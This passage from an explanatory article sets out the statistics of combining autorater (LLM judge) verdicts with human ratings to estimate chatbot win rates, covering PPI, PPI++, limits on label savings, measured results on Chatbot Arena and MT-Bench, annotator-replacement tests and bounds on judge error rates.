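For an autorater with 20% errors and a true win rate of 60%, the variance is 0.246/10,000 + 0.198/200, or about 0.00102, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. With the 200 human verdicts alone, the standard error would be 3.5 points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, so having the autorater judge a million more pairs would hardly reduce it.

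With a poor autorater, this correction can give a worse estimate than the human ratings alone. If the true win rate is 50% and the autorater's errors favor each side equally often, the variance of the gap between human and autorater verdicts equals the autorater's error rate, while the variance of the human verdicts is 0.25. An autorater that disagrees with people on more than a quarter of pairs therefore makes the estimate noisier than using only the human ratings.

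An improved version, PPI++, gives the autorater a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (autorater's average on the N pairs − its average on the n pairs)

The best weight is the covariance of the human and autorater verdicts, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the autorater's verdicts. In the example it is about 0.57, so the estimate is 61% + 0.57 × (56% − 57%), or 60.4%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the autorater's verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human ratings.

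A developer has to estimate the weight from the ratings. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes a method that tries many weights at once and shifts towards those that work best as human ratings arrive. In a simulation where 10% of outputs were failures, the method settled on a weight of about 0.9 for an autorater that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one that was right 90% of the time, and about zero for one that was right 70% of the time.

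### How many ratings does the correction save?

With unlimited machine verdicts and the best weight, PPI reduces the number of human ratings needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and autorater verdicts. If the win rate is 50% and errors are even, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. The last column gives the number of human ratings needed to estimate the win rate to within three points, with 95% confidence:

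| Agreement | Correlation ρ | Saving factor | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 1 | 1,067 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 800 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.56 | 683 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 544 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 | 384 |
| 97.5% | 0.95 | 10.3 | 104 |

A tenfold saving requires closer agreement between the autorater and human raters than most preference ratings allow. If single raters err independently on 20% of pairs, even a perfect autorater agrees with them only 80% of the time, and the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1.56. If people's tastes split 60/40 on every pair, an autorater that always picks the majority's choice saves only 4%. Averaging several votes on each pair would raise the correlation, but the developer would have to pay for the extra votes.

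An autorater's imperfect correlation with human ratings limits how much money it can save. Suppose a human rating costs $1, a machine verdict costs $0.01, and their correlation is 0.7. To match the precision of 1,000 human ratings, a developer could combine 5,000 machine verdicts with 565 human ratings. This would reduce the total cost from $1,000 to $615, a saving of 38%.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning such a study. If human ratings alone would require *n\** ratings, then

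1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

where *N* is now the total number of items the machine judges, including the *n* that people also rate. In Kim's example, the target is the precision of 200 human ratings and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 machine ratings, 65 human ratings are enough, and no number of machine ratings could reduce this below 60. But a ρ² of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84. With the 0.35 of the autorater in the chatbot example, the same design needs about 135 human ratings.

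The human ratings should also go where the autorater is weakest. Kim considers 1,000 items in two equal groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design with the fewest human ratings uses 94, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, while a design that puts most of the ratings in the first group needs 195 for the same precision. However, the best split needed at most 12.9% fewer ratings than rating the same share of every group in Kim's comparisons, and barely 2% fewer when the groups differed moderately.

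### When can the saving not exceed two?

Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for evaluating the newest models. If the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. For right-or-wrong scores on randomly sampled items, this limit applies to every unbiased correction method that treats the judge as a black box.

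Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. The judge is most useful if it catches every failure and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, but only half of those are real failures, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a saving factor of 1.8. As both error rates fall together, the best possible factor approaches two. If all the judge's mistakes are instead missed failures, it approves every answer and saves no human ratings, even though it still agrees with the true scores 90% of the time.

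For exam questions, the model's score is its accuracy, so the theorem roughly means that a judge no better at the test than the model it marks cannot reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For preference ratings, the model's score is its win rate, which depends on its opponent. A chatbot far more capable than the autorater may still win only 55% of comparisons with another strong chatbot. If the autorater agrees with people 80% of the time, its agreement rate exceeds the chatbot's win rate and the theorem does not apply.

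The theorem therefore covers mainly lopsided contests, such as a chatbot that wins (or, by symmetry, loses) 90% of the time under an autorater with 85% agreement. In a close contest, the limit on the saving is 1/(1 − ρ²), which exceeds two once agreement passes about 85%. Most agreement figures for preference ratings are lower than that, so the saving usually stays below two anyway.

Dorner and colleagues name two exceptions that matter for trained autoraters: judging may be much easier than the task itself, or there may be plenty of data for training a specialised evaluator. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, their more general limit is four instead of two.

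### What savings have researchers measured?

Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings factor on MMLU was below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. The MT-Bench analysis left out ties, which probably included many of the hardest pairs, so the saving on a full set of comparisons would be smaller.

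They also found that a judge was more useful when it gave a probability instead of a single answer, which is another reason to train an autorater to predict vote shares. But the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model.

The most relevant test used votes from Chatbot Arena. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, took 16,000 human votes on 20 chatbots, hid all but a small number, and had GPT-4o-mini judge every pair. To rank the chatbots, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a corrected loss:

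loss = human loss on labelled pairs − λ × autorater loss on labelled pairs + λ × autorater loss on the other pairs

Each term is an average, and "autorater loss" means the usual loss with the autorater's verdicts in place of human votes. The gain in precision was equivalent to 20% to 25% more human votes. With 200 human votes and a range of other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%, so 200 votes gave the same precision as 240 to 270. By the simple formula, that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.41 to 0.51.

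A trained autorater may do better than these prompted judges. If wins and errors were evenly balanced, Skywork-Reward-V2's 77.3% agreement with the human votes in PPE would give a saving factor of about 1.42, compared with at most 1.09 for earlier open reward models. Better training therefore noticeably reduces the number of human ratings needed, but by much less than a factor of ten.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using judges with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers those below 0.2 too poor to use. By that standard, the Chatbot Arena judges were poor or borderline. Arawjo's software also does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Running significance tests on raw machine scores instead is worse. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the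 risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a consistent judge's scores have too little random noise to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

### Why each new chatbot needs its own ratings

PPI's guarantee requires the human-rated pairs to be a random sample. If people rate only easy pairs, or only answers from last year's chatbots, the gap between human and machine verdicts may be different on the other pairs. Boyeau and colleagues offer a version that adjusts for known differences in the mix of prompts, but it cannot show how well an autorater will judge a style of answer that no human has rated.

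*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so a developer generally cannot carry them over from one agent (a model that performs tasks in many steps) to another. Where the human ratings do not cover the new agent, the paper recommends reporting a range of possible results instead of one corrected figure.

Many leaderboards also choose the next comparison based on earlier votes, which violates the usual assumption that the sampling plan is fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built this way.

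### Can a model replace a rater?

Developers often want to know only whether a model is as good as one more human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters.

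Suppose that, on 100 items, the model does at least as well as the absent rater on 75, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 80. These counts both include the 55 items on which they tie. The rater leads by 0.05. Because a model is cheaper, the test allows it to be slightly worse, by a margin of 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the rater's lead is significantly smaller than the margin. In this example, it is for a margin of 0.2 but not for 0.1. The model passes overall if it meets this standard against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

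Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some method of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset that asked raters to compare two chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of raters on 68% of its items but still failed. MT-Bench had only about two raters per item, so removing one often left a single person to compare against. Disagreement between raters makes the test harder to pass.

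The test also requires the same raters to judge the same items, which rarely happens when thousands of people each cast a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human votes per item, replaces one with the model's verdict, and measures agreement within each group of three. The model passes if the replacement reliably increases disagreement by less than 10%. On MultiPref, human agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.28, so disagreement is 0.72 and agreement must fall by less than 0.072 for the model to pass.

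About 100 items were often enough for the test. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 35.3% passed the test with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47.3% passed with the best prompt for each combination. One image dataset had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test. On that dataset, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

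Passing the test means less for preference ratings, because people agree on them so little. In most of the preference datasets, agreement (alpha) was below 0.2. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

An autorater that clearly passes the test can still produce biased win rates. Human raters have different biases, which partly cancel out when their ratings are averaged, but a single autorater applies the same biases to every pair. It can therefore be as good as a typical rater on single items and still give a less accurate average than a group of raters. A developer can use the test to decide whether an autorater may label individual items, but should still correct its win rates with human ratings.

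### What if only bounds on the errors are known?

If a developer knew the autorater's error rates exactly, it would be easy to undo the bias. In the first example, the autorater counts 80% of wins and 20% of losses as wins, so

true win rate = (0.56 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 60%

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires the developer to estimate both error rates from human ratings, and it divides by a number below one, which magnifies any estimation error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction gave confidence intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ did better, but its 90% intervals were still 27 to 30 points wide on average.

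Bounds on the error rates require weaker assumptions. Suppose the developer knows only that the autorater correctly labels at least 75% of wins and at least 75% of losses, and the autorater reports a win rate of 56%. The true win rate is then at most 0.56/0.75, or 75%, and the true loss rate is at most 0.44/0.75, or 59%. The win rate therefore lies between 41% and 75%, however many pairs the autorater judges. To prove that the new chatbot wins more than half the time, the developer would have to know that the autorater correctly labels more than 88% of losses. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives limits of this kind from separately validated bounds on a judge's accuracy.

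Researchers can also combine bounds with human ratings. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small sample of human ratings and uses them in a test for certifying models, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within plausible ranges. Without these ranges, a small sample can produce absurd estimates of the judge's accuracy.

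On toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. Treating items separately according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30% in the best case. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues compute the ranges from the same human labels as the rest of the estimate and set them as 75% intervals, so the ranges will sometimes exclude the true error rate. When they do, the estimate has some bias but less random error. That can be a good trade with 50 human ratings, but if a developer fixes the ranges in advance and gets them wrong, the bias remains no matter how many ratings the developer collects.
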